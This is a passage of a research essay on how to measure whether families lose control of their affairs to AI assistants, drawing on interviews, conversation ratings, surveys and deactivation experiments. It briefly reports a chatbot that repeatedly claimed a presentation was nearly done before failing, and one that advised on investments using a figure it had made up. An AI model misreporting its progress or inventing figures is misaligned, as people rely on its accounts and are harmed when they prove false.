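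However, someone in the home, rather than the assistant, may be setting the agenda. If one parent told the assistant a year ago to put the cheapest policies first, the other is now choosing from a list their partner shaped. Koshy and colleagues found something similar about pilots' values. Blaming the AI for the missing options would overlook the person who wrote the instruction.

### What to record for each person

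Four things seem worth recording for everyone in the home. These entries are invented:

| | Parent who set it up | Other parent | Fourteen-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can change the settings | Yes | No | No |
| Can override the assistant | On anything | On groceries | On their own dinner |
| Insurers seen, out of 40 | 3 | 1 | None |
| Can leave the service | Yes, by closing the account | Can stop using it, but it still plans the meals | No |

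The researcher should give people a task rather than rely on their answers, since someone may wrongly believe they can change a setting. Each person could try to add a food they dislike to the list of things to avoid. They should do this alone, because in the study by Schulz and colleagues, some people changed their floor plans after seeing the one drawn by the person who ran the system. The interviewers later asked that person to leave the call so they could speak to the others privately.

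The columns need not match, and the child's is the least likely to, so it makes more sense to compare each person with their own position six months earlier. The table also needs a column for anyone outside the home who still has access, such as a landlord or a former partner.

Whether someone can opt out is the hardest entry to fill in honestly. The other parent can delete the app, but the assistant will still order the food they eat and may keep its data about them. Short of moving out, they can opt out fully only if the rest of the family agrees.

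### When one person always defers

The model describes who is able to decide, which may differ from how a family actually behaves. For example, two parents may both have to approve the insurance, which makes them a decisive coalition of two. If one parent always agrees to the other's choice, the other decides in practice, even though the first has a veto.

To test whether the parent who set up the assistant has more control over family decisions, a researcher could ask each parent separately what they would choose before they discuss it. Suppose they disagree on 12 decisions in a year and the parent who set up the assistant gets their way on 11. If each parent were equally likely to prevail, a split at least that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. But the other parent may not have cared much about those 12 decisions, or may have got their way on everything to do with school. The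 researcher would need to ask how much each decision mattered to each parent and look at several areas of family life.

Families also seldom have fixed rules about who decides. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) argues that control in a home needs to change with context more than formal roles allow. A couple might need to agree about insurance in a month when money is tight, but leave it to whoever is free in another month.

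The earlier table shows only who is needed to renew the policy, but who can block a renewal matters too. When both parents had to agree, either could block a renewal alone. If the assistant now renews alone but either parent can cancel within two weeks, the parents have kept much of that power, provided they notice the renewal in time.

Moon and Boudreaux's end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices, is also hard to apply to a home. In a country, it would mean that one fixed group decided everything. But a couple who have to agree on everything would also fit it, and few people would say they had lost their agency.

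Someone who nearly always defers may still have control if their objections affect decisions. If a parent who usually defers objects to an insurer once in two years and the family switches, that parent has a real veto. If they have never objected, the record cannot show whether they were content or thought objecting would be pointless, so someone would have to ask them.

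## What people report and what their conversations show

Asking people whether they still control their affairs only works if they would notice losing control. The parents would quickly notice the wrong groceries, but they might not notice that neither had formed their own opinion of an insurer in two years, because each renewal would still feel like their decision.

Researchers have interviewed and surveyed people about AI and read their conversations with it. People can describe how AI has changed their lives, though they may be mistaken. Conversation logs contain what users asked and what the assistant replied, but usually not what the users did afterwards.

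### Five kinds of perceived agency

Beacock and colleagues conducted the most detailed interviews, with 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and June 2025. Participants first recorded short videos about three noteworthy experiences with AI. The researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work, and many went through their recent chats with the interviewer. In each country, four participants each spoke for another hour together with a friend or relative, which let the researchers compare the two accounts.

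People described gains in five kinds of agency:

| Kind | What people felt better able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Complete tasks | Identifying a door part from a photo in order to fix the door |
| Cognitive | Organise thoughts and form opinions | Using long philosophical chats to structure one's thinking |
| Affective | Understand and manage emotions | Getting back to clear judgement when angry |
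| Relational | Understand and deal with other people | Preparing for an interview by comparing personality profiles |
| Structural | Deal with institutions and complex systems | Koh questioning his son's clinicians |

Most participants reported more than one kind of gain. Structural gains were less common than the others, and people who felt more capable in their own lives rarely felt more able to influence the labour market, the government or AI.

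Some of these gains are much easier to verify than others. Anyone can check whether a repaired door closes. One participant in Singapore credited AI with her higher pay and the respect of her male colleagues, which is plausible, but she might have advanced without it. It is harder still to know whether someone's thinking has become more structured, even for that person.

### Carrying on after serious mistakes

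One participant, a business owner called Rhonda in the study, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, and felt that AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80% and helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

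A chatbot gave a medical student called Sal investment advice based on a figure it had made up. He said the error had not made him more cautious, because he had never trusted the chatbot. Beacock and colleagues think their participants weighed how much more capable AI made them feel against the possible consequences of its mistakes. Older theories of automation hold instead that people trust a machine more as it proves reliable and withdraw their trust when it fails.

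This can be a sensible way to decide, provided people see the mistakes. Rhonda found out in time to make her own slides. A family that had not yet discovered its insurance policy was bad would feel the benefit of using AI every week and have no reason to count the mistake against it.

People whose lives were unstable felt they had gained the most agency. Angela, who was juggling several jobs and had recently lost a parent, called her chatbot her nutritionist, her adviser and her "big sister". She credited it with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with a strong circle of friends, mostly used AI for administration and felt it had made him more efficient. Another participant, who had long felt in charge of his life, reported no gain in agency.

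Angela may have had more to gain, since an adviser helps most when someone has nobody else to ask. But people under strain may also be more inclined to credit a chatbot with changes they made themselves. The interviews aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Self-doubt also mattered. One woman kept getting stuck revising emails because she believed that anything ChatGPT wrote was better than what she could write.

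These gains may be unrepresentative, because people who felt less capable with AI had probably stopped using it. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, funded the research, but the paper also reports participants' fears of dependence. One man had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself, "You're getting dumb." The paper also predates the widespread use of agents, so participants asked for advice and then acted on it themselves.

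### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for loss of control in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without asking the users about it. A small Claude model first removed conversations where loss of control was hardly relevant, such as coding help. A larger one then rated the rest for disempowerment potential, meaning how far the conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

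Each of the three received a rating of none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, asking "should I send this now?" would be mild. Regularly asking what to do about significant matters would be moderate, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life would be severe. The approximate rates, most of which come from Anthropic's own summary of the research, were:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
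|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe potential of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The moderate rating for actions was about 50 times as common as the severe one and is probably more relevant to a household.

The overall rates are low partly because about 40% of conversations with Claude involved software development, which had almost no disempowerment potential. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of at least one kind (the figure is nearer 9.5% in the chart in Anthropic's summary). The rate for a family that mainly uses its assistant for personal advice and difficult messages would be closer to these figures than to the overall rate.

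Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The headline figures depend on the distinction between those two levels, so the results are better for comparing topics than for counting cases.

### Potential, harm and dependence

A conversation can have disempowerment potential without causing harm. Sharma and colleagues draw a comparison with a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor uses it to do what the patient would want. Likewise, if a parent lets the assistant write every message to the grandmother, the conversations could get the same rating whether or not the messages say what the parent means.

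The logs contain some signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs or acted on them. In 0.018%, about 1 in 5,600, they appeared to have acted against their values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound, since people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot. But at rates this low, even rare classifier errors matter a lot. If the classifier wrongly detected a regretted action in just one conversation in 10,000, more than half of the regretted actions it counted would be errors.

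Single conversations also cannot show whether someone depends on an assistant. Suppose 1,000 people each have 20 conversations about their relationships, and 8% of the 20,000 conversations have moderate or severe potential. Those 1,600 conversations could be all the conversations of just 80 people, or they could be spread across all 1,000, with most people having one or two. The rate would be 8% either way, but only the first case looks like dependence.

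Dependence can also consist of conversations that each look harmless. If parents ask a chatbot what to cook every night for a year, no single request would worry anybody. Conversely, someone who writes that they can't get through the day without the chatbot may be recently bereaved and feel differently in a month. Sharma and colleagues rated conversations for reliance and found severe signs of it in about 1 in 2,500, but they could not follow users from one conversation to the next. A household study could do this if the family agreed to share its chat history.

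### A rise that is hard to explain

Disempowerment potential seems to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so for this comparison Sharma and colleagues used over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

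The increase may reflect a change in who rates conversations, or why they rate them. Suppose 40 of 1,000 rated conversations have moderate or severe potential, and 300 others are complaints about basic errors. If a better model eliminates those errors, only 700 rated conversations remain, and the same 40 make up 5.7% of them instead of 4%, even though nobody is using the assistant differently.

Other explanations are that users became more comfortable discussing their problems, that more vulnerable people joined, or that newer models behaved differently. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it happened over several months, so the releases are probably not the only cause. A shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the rise either, because the rate also rose within the highest-risk topics. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation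 is right.

In the same data, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. This could mean that people like being told what to do, or that the help was good. Approval was below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or made judgements that were not their own. The lower approval is weaker evidence than it seems, because regret was one of the main signs used to classify these conversations, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give a thumbs up.

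People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still approved more than average, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. So people may notice when a message they sent does not sound like them, but a false belief feels the same as a true one. If the parents wrongly thought their policy covered flooding, that belief would feel true to them.

Another option is to test the assistant itself. HumanAgencyBench uses simulated requests to score, for instance, whether a chatbot leaves important decisions to the user. The scores could help a family choose an assistant that is less likely to take over, but they cannot show whether anyone in the home has lost control, because the benchmark doesn't test people.

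### What surveys ask about control

A survey could simply ask people how much control they have, but the main recent one came closer to asking about ability. For Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 5,119 US adults answered questions about AI in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and 37% of those users were extremely or very confident in their ability to use them. This is confidence in operating the tool, which a person could have while being unable to manage without it. Pew also asked users whether chatbots help or hurt them in five ways:

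| | Helps | Neither | Hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How productive you are | 61% | 29% | 9% |
| How informed you are | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| How creative you are | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| How happy you are | 16% | 74% | 9% |
| Your relationships with other people | 13% | 72% | 15% |

Participants in the ethnography often felt that AI had helped them deal with other people, but the last row shows that slightly more chatbot users in general thought it hurt their relationships than thought it helped. The difference may be because Beacock and colleagues chose heavy users, while 31% of the users in Pew's survey opened a chatbot less than several times a week.

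Pew held back some of its February questions, and those it has released do not cover how much control people feel they have. *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives*, a reposted news story about what appears to be an earlier Pew survey, reports that 57% of Americans felt they had little or no control over how AI is used in their lives, and that 61% wanted more control. These answers are hard to apply to a household, because someone might say "little control" when thinking of software at their bank or employer while having full control over the assistant at home. A question about a particular decision, such as whether the person could have stopped the last insurance renewal, would be more useful.

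In April 2026, Anthropic launched a survey that compared about 9,700 Claude users' answers about their work with a sample of each person's sessions. The people who most often handed over whole tasks were the most optimistic. They were more likely than others to expect AI to improve their pay, job security, chances of finding a new job, autonomy, sense of meaning and contact with people over the next year.

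Optimism about AI may lead people to delegate, rather than delegation making them optimistic. Anthropic found much the same pattern after adjusting for how long people had used Claude, but that is only a rough proxy for enthusiasm. The sample was also unusual, with about 30% in computing and mathematical jobs and only 12% women.

In the same survey, 68% said they learned more with AI, and heavy delegators were about as likely to say so as anyone else. This could be because delegating does no harm to learning or because people don't notice the harm. The high-school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot thought they had learned as much as their classmates, but they did worse on the exam. Anthropic accepts that its data do not rule out skill erosion.

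### Do people misjudge their own reliance?

Two papers from May 2026 address this question, though neither directly shows that individuals misjudge how much they rely on AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used short tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. People who only read the tasks said they would prefer to use AI for 33% of them, while people who did the tasks with a chatbot available used it for 47%. The gap was wider for the easier tasks, at 20% against 38%.

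Yu and colleagues used separate groups so that people would not feel bound by their own predictions. The experiment therefore cannot show that any particular person was wrong about themselves. People were also stating a preference rather than forecasting their behaviour. The chat window sat directly below the answer box, and a single prompt counted as using AI, even if the person was only curious or checking an answer.

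The results on time are more convincing. People expected AI to save them about 56 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance. On the easier tasks it made them about ten seconds slower, since typing or pasting a prompt takes longer than adding two numbers. Using AI did not correct this mistake, at least within one session. People who had to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% of those who had first worked alone, and they were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

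Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, developed a way to measure reliance without asking people about it:

*offloading score* = (*m* − *n*) / *m*

Here *n* is the number of steps the person took with AI, and *m* is the number an average person would have needed without it. If a parent chose an insurer in 12 steps with the assistant and an average person would have needed 40 without it, the score would be 28/40, or 0.7. To calculate the score, software records keystrokes, clicks and screenshots. A language model converts the recording into a list of steps, then replaces each step that involved AI with the steps a person might have taken instead.

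Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance developers, who had either one hour or four to build a web application. People tend to rely more on tools when they are short of time, and the average score was higher in the one-hour group, at 0.45 against 0.31. The developers' own ratings of their mental load were almost identical in the two groups, so a survey of mental load would have missed the difference in reliance. Someone in a hurry can hand over more of the work and still find the rest just as tiring, so the similar ratings do not mean the developers were wrong about their reliance.

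In a home, the score could overstate how much work people hand over to AI. A parent who uses AI to compare insurers, but would otherwise have just renewed the old policy, has not handed over 28 steps of work. A high score is also not necessarily bad. Eleven of the developers had moderate or high scores and still understood the code they had produced well, and five of them said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build. Among the rest, higher scores went with poorer understanding (a correlation of −0.44), but across all 40 developers the relationship was weak (−0.15).

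People's judgements can still contain information that their behaviour does not. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who never learned the right answers rated the unhelpful chatbots as less persuasive and more deceptive, yet did not rely on them any less. If asked how good their assistant was, the parents might therefore express doubts that do not show in what they approve.

People also sometimes rely on AI too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to ignore AI advice they should have taken. The paper also argues that a fluent explanation can make people feel they understand something they have only read.

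### Knowing one's own life

One reading of this evidence is that people know their own lives and are gaining agency. Koh is better placed than any researcher to say whether he can now hold his own with a clinician. The participants in the ethnography were not naive about AI, and many described losses as well as gains. If agency means acting on one's own aims, the person who has those aims must be the main source of evidence about it.

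The other reading is that people's sense of agency no longer matches what they can actually do. The mathematics students overestimated what they had learned, people in the simple-task experiments overestimated the time they would save, and access to a chatbot made Shaw and Nave's participants more confident even though the chatbot was wrong half the time.

These readings conflict less than they seem to, because people are making different claims. People who say "I got it done" are usually right, but the evidence suggests that without a test, people are poor judges of whether they have become more capable. Angela's account contains both kinds of claim. She would know whether her manager lost the job, but whether she could now handle another bad manager without the chatbot is an open question.

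Some observations would help to separate the two readings in a household:

| Observation | If people are right about their gains | If the feeling has departed from capacity |
|---|---|---|
| They predict their score on a task without AI, then do it | The prediction is close | The prediction is too high, most of all among heavy users |
| They explain a recent decision in their own words | They can say what they gave up and why | They repeat the assistant's reasons or have none |
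| A relative or a written record confirms the benefit | The benefit usually appears | It often doesn't |
| They review the same decisions six months later | They would mostly decide the same way | They regret more of them |
| The assistant makes more harmless planted errors | They feel less in control | They feel just as much in control |

The prediction test is probably the most useful because it compares what each person believes they can do with what that person can do. Yu and colleagues' design could not make this comparison. The researcher has to collect the prediction before the person sees the task. The study should also include people who use little AI, since most people misjudge themselves to some extent.

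A parent who claims only to get more done with the assistant may still be right even if they do poorly on a test without it. The researcher should therefore ask what kind of gain the parent is claiming before choosing how to test it.

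## Whether the measures together would give early warning

Each measure described so far can mislead a researcher who uses it alone, and combining them might help. Part of the case for collecting them is the claim that data from individual homes would reveal a loss of control before aggregate statistics did. Simple arithmetic shows that averages can hide such a loss, but nobody has tested whether household data would reveal it sooner.

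### How an average hides a loss

Suppose a researcher gives 1,000 homes a control score out of 100, and all of them start at 70. A year later, 100 homes have dropped to 40 and the other 900 have risen slightly.

| | Homes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Gaining control | 900 | 70 | 74 |
| All homes | 1,000 | 70 | 70.6 |

The new average is (100 × 40 + 900 × 74) / 1,000 = 70.6, so it has gone up even though one home in ten has lost 30 points. It would fall below 70 only if at least 118 homes lost that much. The median is even more misleading, because it rises to 74.

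The share of homes scoring below 50 rises from zero to 10%, an obvious change. That share is also an aggregate statistic, so the problem is averaging rather than national figures in general. A statistical office would catch this loss if it published the low end of the distribution, provided that someone had measured control in the homes.

### What a yearly sample can detect

A national survey could estimate that share if it reached enough people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics planned on 8,520 respondents a year for the American Time Use Survey, according to its *Information Collection Activities; Comment Request* (2025), but it has been getting fewer. The Bureau's *American Time Use Survey Technical Note* reports about 7,700 for 2024. The results in the Bureau's *American Time Use Survey* (2026) are based on about 6,100 interviews in 2025, when a government shutdown stopped the calls for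 six weeks.

Suppose the survey included a question that identified people who had lost control of their affairs, and the share rose from 5% to 6% in a year. The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from interviewing a sample instead of everyone. For a difference between two years with *n* people in each, it is

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

Researchers usually want a change of at least two standard errors before they take it seriously. The rise of one percentage point would be this many standard errors:

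| People interviewed each year | Whole sample | A tenth of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 8,520 (planned) | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 7,700 (as in 2024) | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 6,100 (as in 2025) | 2.4 | 0.8 |

These figures assume a simple random sample. The real survey deliberately interviews more people about weekends, so its errors are probably somewhat larger.

The survey could therefore just about detect the change in the whole country, but not in a group that makes up a tenth of it, such as single parents. At the 2025 sample size, the share in that group would have to rise from 5% to nearly 8% for the change to reach two standard errors. Detecting a rise to 6% would take about 4,200 interviews a year within the group, or 42,000 overall. A *Note to Reviewer* on public comments about the survey rules out a larger sample for lack of money and suggests that outside sponsors pay for extra questions instead.

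The results also arrive late. The Bureau published its 2025 figures on 25 June 2026, so a change that began in January 2025 took almost 18 months to appear. A study of a few hundred homes could report within weeks, but so could a national survey that was set up to do it. The US Census Bureau already publishes figures on businesses' use of AI every two weeks. Goldschlag reports in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, that in November 2025 the Census Bureau widened its question from AI used in producing goods and services to AI used in any business function. The reported share of firms using AI jumped from 10% to 17%. A household survey that changed its definition of an assistant could create a false trend in the same way.

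### Following the same homes

The time-use survey interviews different people every year, so it cannot show whether the same homes keep scoring low, and a bigger sample would not fix this. If 10% of homes scored below 50 in both 2027 and 2028, the survey would give the same result whether the same homes were stuck for two years or different homes each had a bad year, because of a new baby or a redundancy, and then recovered.

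A panel of the same homes can tell these apart. It also measures change more precisely, because each home serves as its own comparison:

*variance of the change* = 2*σ*²(1 − *r*)

Here *σ* is the spread of scores between homes and *r* is the correlation between a home's scores in the two years. With fresh samples, *r* is zero. If *r* is 0.8, a panel of 600 homes measures the average change as precisely as fresh samples of 3,000 homes each year.

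Panel studies also have problems. A household may not remain the same unit, because couples separate and children leave. Families whose affairs are getting worse may be more likely to drop out. If researchers select the lowest scorers, that group will tend to score higher next time even if nothing has changed, because some of them were only having a bad week.

The United States already has a short panel in the Current Population Survey, a monthly employment survey that covers more than 65,000 households. The people who keep time diaries come from households that have completed eight interviews for it. Goldschlag recommends adding questions about AI use at work and at home, which would be an inexpensive way to follow many households for a while. But the survey lets one member of a household answer for the others, so the answers would be poor evidence of whether the others have any say.

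### Reading the measures together

If a panel did collect several measures from each home, the natural place to start would be with homes where delegation had risen, to see what else had changed:

| Delegation | Catch rate | Unaided skill | Contestability | Suggested reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Steady | Steady | Steady | Useful help |
| Up | Down | Down | Down | Erosion of control |
| Up | Down | Steady | Steady | Saving attention, or early complacency. Does the home still catch expensive errors? |
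| Up | Steady | Down | Steady | Letting a skill go. Does anyone need it to judge the assistant? |
| Up | Steady | Steady | Down | A change outside the home. Have homes without an assistant lost it too? |
| Steady | Down | Down | Down | Probably another cause, such as illness or a new job |

No study has validated this proposed table. It is based on the definitions and on experiments that mostly covered one measure at a time. Most homes would probably fall in the mixed rows, where the table gives researchers only a question to investigate.

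Even the row for erosion is less useful than it looks, because measurements are noisy. Suppose control is eroding in 100 of 1,000 homes. Each of the three measures shows a fall in 60% of those homes, and also, by chance, in 10% of the stable ones. If the errors are independent, the results depend heavily on how many falls it takes to raise an alarm:

| Alarm when | Eroding homes flagged, out of 100 | Stable homes flagged, out of 900 |
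|---|---|---|
| Any of the three falls | 94 | 244 |
| At least two fall | 65 | 25 |
| All three fall | 22 | 1 |

Waiting for all three measures to signal a problem would miss most of the homes in trouble. Requiring two out of three seems a reasonable compromise with these numbers. In practice the errors would be correlated, since a parent with flu will catch fewer mistakes, do worse on a test and miss an appeal deadline in the same month. The stricter rules would then produce more false alarms than the table shows.

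As with the weighted delegation rate, separate scores are safer than a single index, because whether an index rises or falls can depend on its weights. Suppose a home's catch rate falls from 80 to 60, its contestability score rises from 50 to 65, and its skill score stays at 60. With equal weights, the index falls from 63.3 to 61.7. If contestability counts double, the index rises from 60 to 62.5.

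Any of these measures would also become less reliable once somebody had a reason to raise the score. If a regulator ranked assistants by how many errors their users caught, a company could climb the ranking by letting through more mistakes that are easy to spot, such as the four bottles of detergent. An insurer could raise its customers' success rate on appeal by refusing some valid claims and then approving them when customers appealed. The assistant ranking would be harder to manipulate if an outsider chose the test errors and kept them secret. The insurer's tactic is harder to prevent, but counting the original refusals as well would expose it.

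### Weeks without the assistant

A more direct test of the table is to take the assistant away for randomly chosen weeks and see which households cope. If this interpretation of the table is right, households in the "useful help" row should be annoyed but manage, and those in the "erosion" row should struggle.

The closest experiment so far is by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became slightly less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. Some of them had asked friends or relatives for help they would otherwise have asked a chatbot for. Time spent working did not detectably change.

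At the end of the two weeks, the groups did not differ in how autonomous or competent they felt. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the people who had taken the longer break scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on both. Zhao and colleagues think such effects may take time to develop. That is possible, but only 442 people answered the follow-up, and the experiment did not test whether those who felt more competent were actually more skilled.

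It does show what a household version would have to cope with:

- Dropout was uneven. Zhao and colleagues gave the control group a one-day break partly to prevent this, yet 26% of that group left before the final survey, against 14% of the two-week group. Money may explain it, since completing the long break earned $80 and completing the short one earned $5.71.
- Not everyone complied. Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group kept to the rules.
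- Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who felt they could not manage without it were probably missing.
- At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI less than the control group did. The usage records that 326 people shared showed no clear difference.

Individual experiences varied here too, which the averages don't show. About 42% of the two-week group said the break had improved their social lives, about as many described little or no change, and 9% described a worse or mixed experience.

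In a much smaller study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days and to write a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one. Participants postponed tasks, dropped some, and settled for rougher writing. They found searching the web surprisingly tiring and worried about bothering colleagues with questions. They also felt that the work they finished was more their own.

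All ten said that AI had held back their skills. But Oh and colleagues warn against treating the disruption as evidence of lost skill, because people had arranged their work around a tool that was suddenly missing, which would be disruptive even if their skills were intact.

A household test therefore needs to last longer than the initial disruption. The researcher could set the parents similar tasks on the second day and the fourteenth. If they do badly at first but then return to their old unaided score, they had only lost a routine. If they are still doing badly after two weeks, they have more likely lost a skill. The tasks should have deadlines within the break, or the parents may wait for it to end. Families should keep using the assistant for anything that protects someone's health, such as checking food for nuts.

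### When the assistant goes down

Outages are natural tests because the people affected did not choose them. The drawback is that people look for ways around them. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, recovered fairly quickly, while searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day of the ban.

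*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) still finds effects on output, but treats them as a lower bound for this reason, and as evidence only about the very short run. An analysis summarised in *Beyond Code* (2025) found no significant change overall, although less experienced programmers did more and better work without ChatGPT. If that is right, the average hid a benefit of working without ChatGPT for people who were still learning.

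Households could switch to another assistant in a few minutes, more easily than the Italians could, so a researcher would need to record what they switched to. Most outages are also too short to test anyone's ability to choose insurance. Permanent shutdowns and major changes would be more revealing. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) lists occasions since November 2022 when companies closed or altered AI companions that people were already attached to, and describes what changed, whom it affected and how the company told them. A panel's researchers could use a similar list for household assistants to decide when to check on households.

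### When aggregate figures might move first

Outages also provide evidence against the idea that homes would give the earliest warning. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compared trading during 21 ChatGPT outages in US stock market hours in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same times of day on the previous five trading days. Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during the outages, which suggests that a fair number of them were using ChatGPT to trade.

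Share prices also moved together less during the outages. A single common pattern accounted for 17.0% of price movements across the market at normal times and 11.4% when ChatGPT was down. He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike. The study has no data on individual accounts, so it cannot link anyone's trades to anything a chatbot told them.

If the conclusion is right, a household panel could miss the effect completely. Each family might read the advice, understand it, and buy a sensible fund, so its scores would all be healthy. Only someone looking at the whole market would see that many families had made the same decision using the same source.

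Institutions could also change before homes do. Suppose an insurer replaces its claims staff with software. The parents' habits, catch rate and skills stay the same, but they can no longer reach anyone who could reverse a refusal. They will not find out until they make a claim, perhaps years later, whereas the insurer's appeal figures might show the change within months. Robodebt began like this, with a new calculation inside a government department. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes the related point that planting errors to test human overseers can miss institutional reasons for failure, such as staff who spot a problem but do not respond because they fear liability.

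Early warning is more plausible for checking and unaided skill than for contestability. The first two change inside the home, and no national statistic currently covers them. Contestability depends on organisations outside the home, so researchers running a household panel would probably notice a decline late unless they also had those organisations' records.

### Who would see the data

Measuring any of this in detail means recording what happens in people's homes. An assistant's log could reveal a family's debts and illnesses, and include messages to a grandmother who never agreed to take part. It could also let one parent read what the other had asked, which would create the kind of imbalance the study was supposed to detect.

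Researchers can avoid collecting most of this. Software on the family's device could count the planted errors the family caught and send only the total. But letting people choose what to share leaves gaps. At the follow-up, Zhao and colleagues invited people to share records of how much they had used ChatGPT. About a quarter declined, and they may well differ from those who agreed.

Protecting privacy also makes the data less complete. The Census Bureau withholds figures that might identify a business, and according to Goldschlag, about 28% of the state-level observations in its fortnightly survey are missing as a result. The same precaution in a household panel would tend to remove small groups, which averages already hide.

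The best data belong to the companies that make the assistants. Researchers would need a company's cooperation to alter a recommendation or to see how often a family overrides one. Goldschlag points out that a private firm's customers are not representative and that the firm may stop publishing figures when doing so no longer benefits it. A company would have a reason to stop if the figures showed that its customers were losing control. Goldschlag proposes agreements for AI companies to share information about their business customers with statistical agencies, whose confidentiality rules would protect it. Extending such agreements to families would be a much bigger step and would presumably require each family's consent.

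### A prediction fixed in advance

To show that the measures give early warning, researchers would have to publish the rule for raising an alarm, and the harm the alarm should predict, before any alarm or harm occurs. Otherwise, they could look back at any family that got into difficulties and find a measure that had been falling.

Psychiatry offers a good model. Smit and Snippe (2023), in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness*, followed 41 people who had recovered from depression and were coming off antidepressants. Five times a day for four months, a phone app asked how restless they felt. The first 28 days set each person's own baseline. After that, a running average gave a weight of 0.1 to each new day:

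*new average* = 0.1 × *today's score* + 0.9 × *previous average*

An alarm went off when this average rose too far above the person's baseline. Smit and Snippe had published their analysis plan beforehand. The alarm went off for 15 of the 22 people whose depression returned and for 5 of the 19 who stayed well. For 10 of those 15 people, it came at least a month before the relapse.

The method would suit a household. Suppose a home's weekly checking score averages 70 with a standard deviation of 5. With the same settings, the alarm would go off when the running average fell below about 67. One week at 50 would lower the average only to 68, while a lasting drop to 60 would set off the alarm in the fourth week. However, collecting 28 baseline measurements at one a week would take over six months, and few families would put up with weekly tests. Smit and Snippe also excluded 28 of their original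 69 participants, many because they had too little data.

These settings also produce a false alarm about every 318 measurements, so a panel of 1,000 homes measured weekly would have about three a week even if nothing was wrong. That is manageable if each alarm leads to a phone call, but not if it leads to an official visit.

For households, the published prediction could be that homes where two of the three measures fall will have more problems over the following year, such as missed payments, missed appeal deadlines, or insurance gaps discovered only when someone makes a claim. These outcomes have to be separate from the measures, or the test would be circular. The prediction should also be more accurate than one based only on income, illness and hours of AI use, because the measures add nothing if they merely identify poor and sick families.

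The researchers would also need to record when the relevant national figures first moved, since otherwise they could not tell whether the household measures gave an earlier warning. Even 1,000 homes might be too few for a firm answer. If 5% of them had a serious problem and the alarm caught 65% of those 50 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 52% to 78%.

The test could also mislead if researchers warned every family that triggered an alarm. If the warnings worked, the predicted problems would not happen and the alarms would look false. One solution is to choose at random which families get help immediately and which get it a few months later, with an exception for anything urgent.

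### Slowed recovery as a warning sign

Ecologists have looked for a more general warning sign that might work even when no one knows which harm to expect. Some systems, such as a clear lake that can turn murky, seem to have tipping points. In theory, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point, an effect researchers call critical slowing down.

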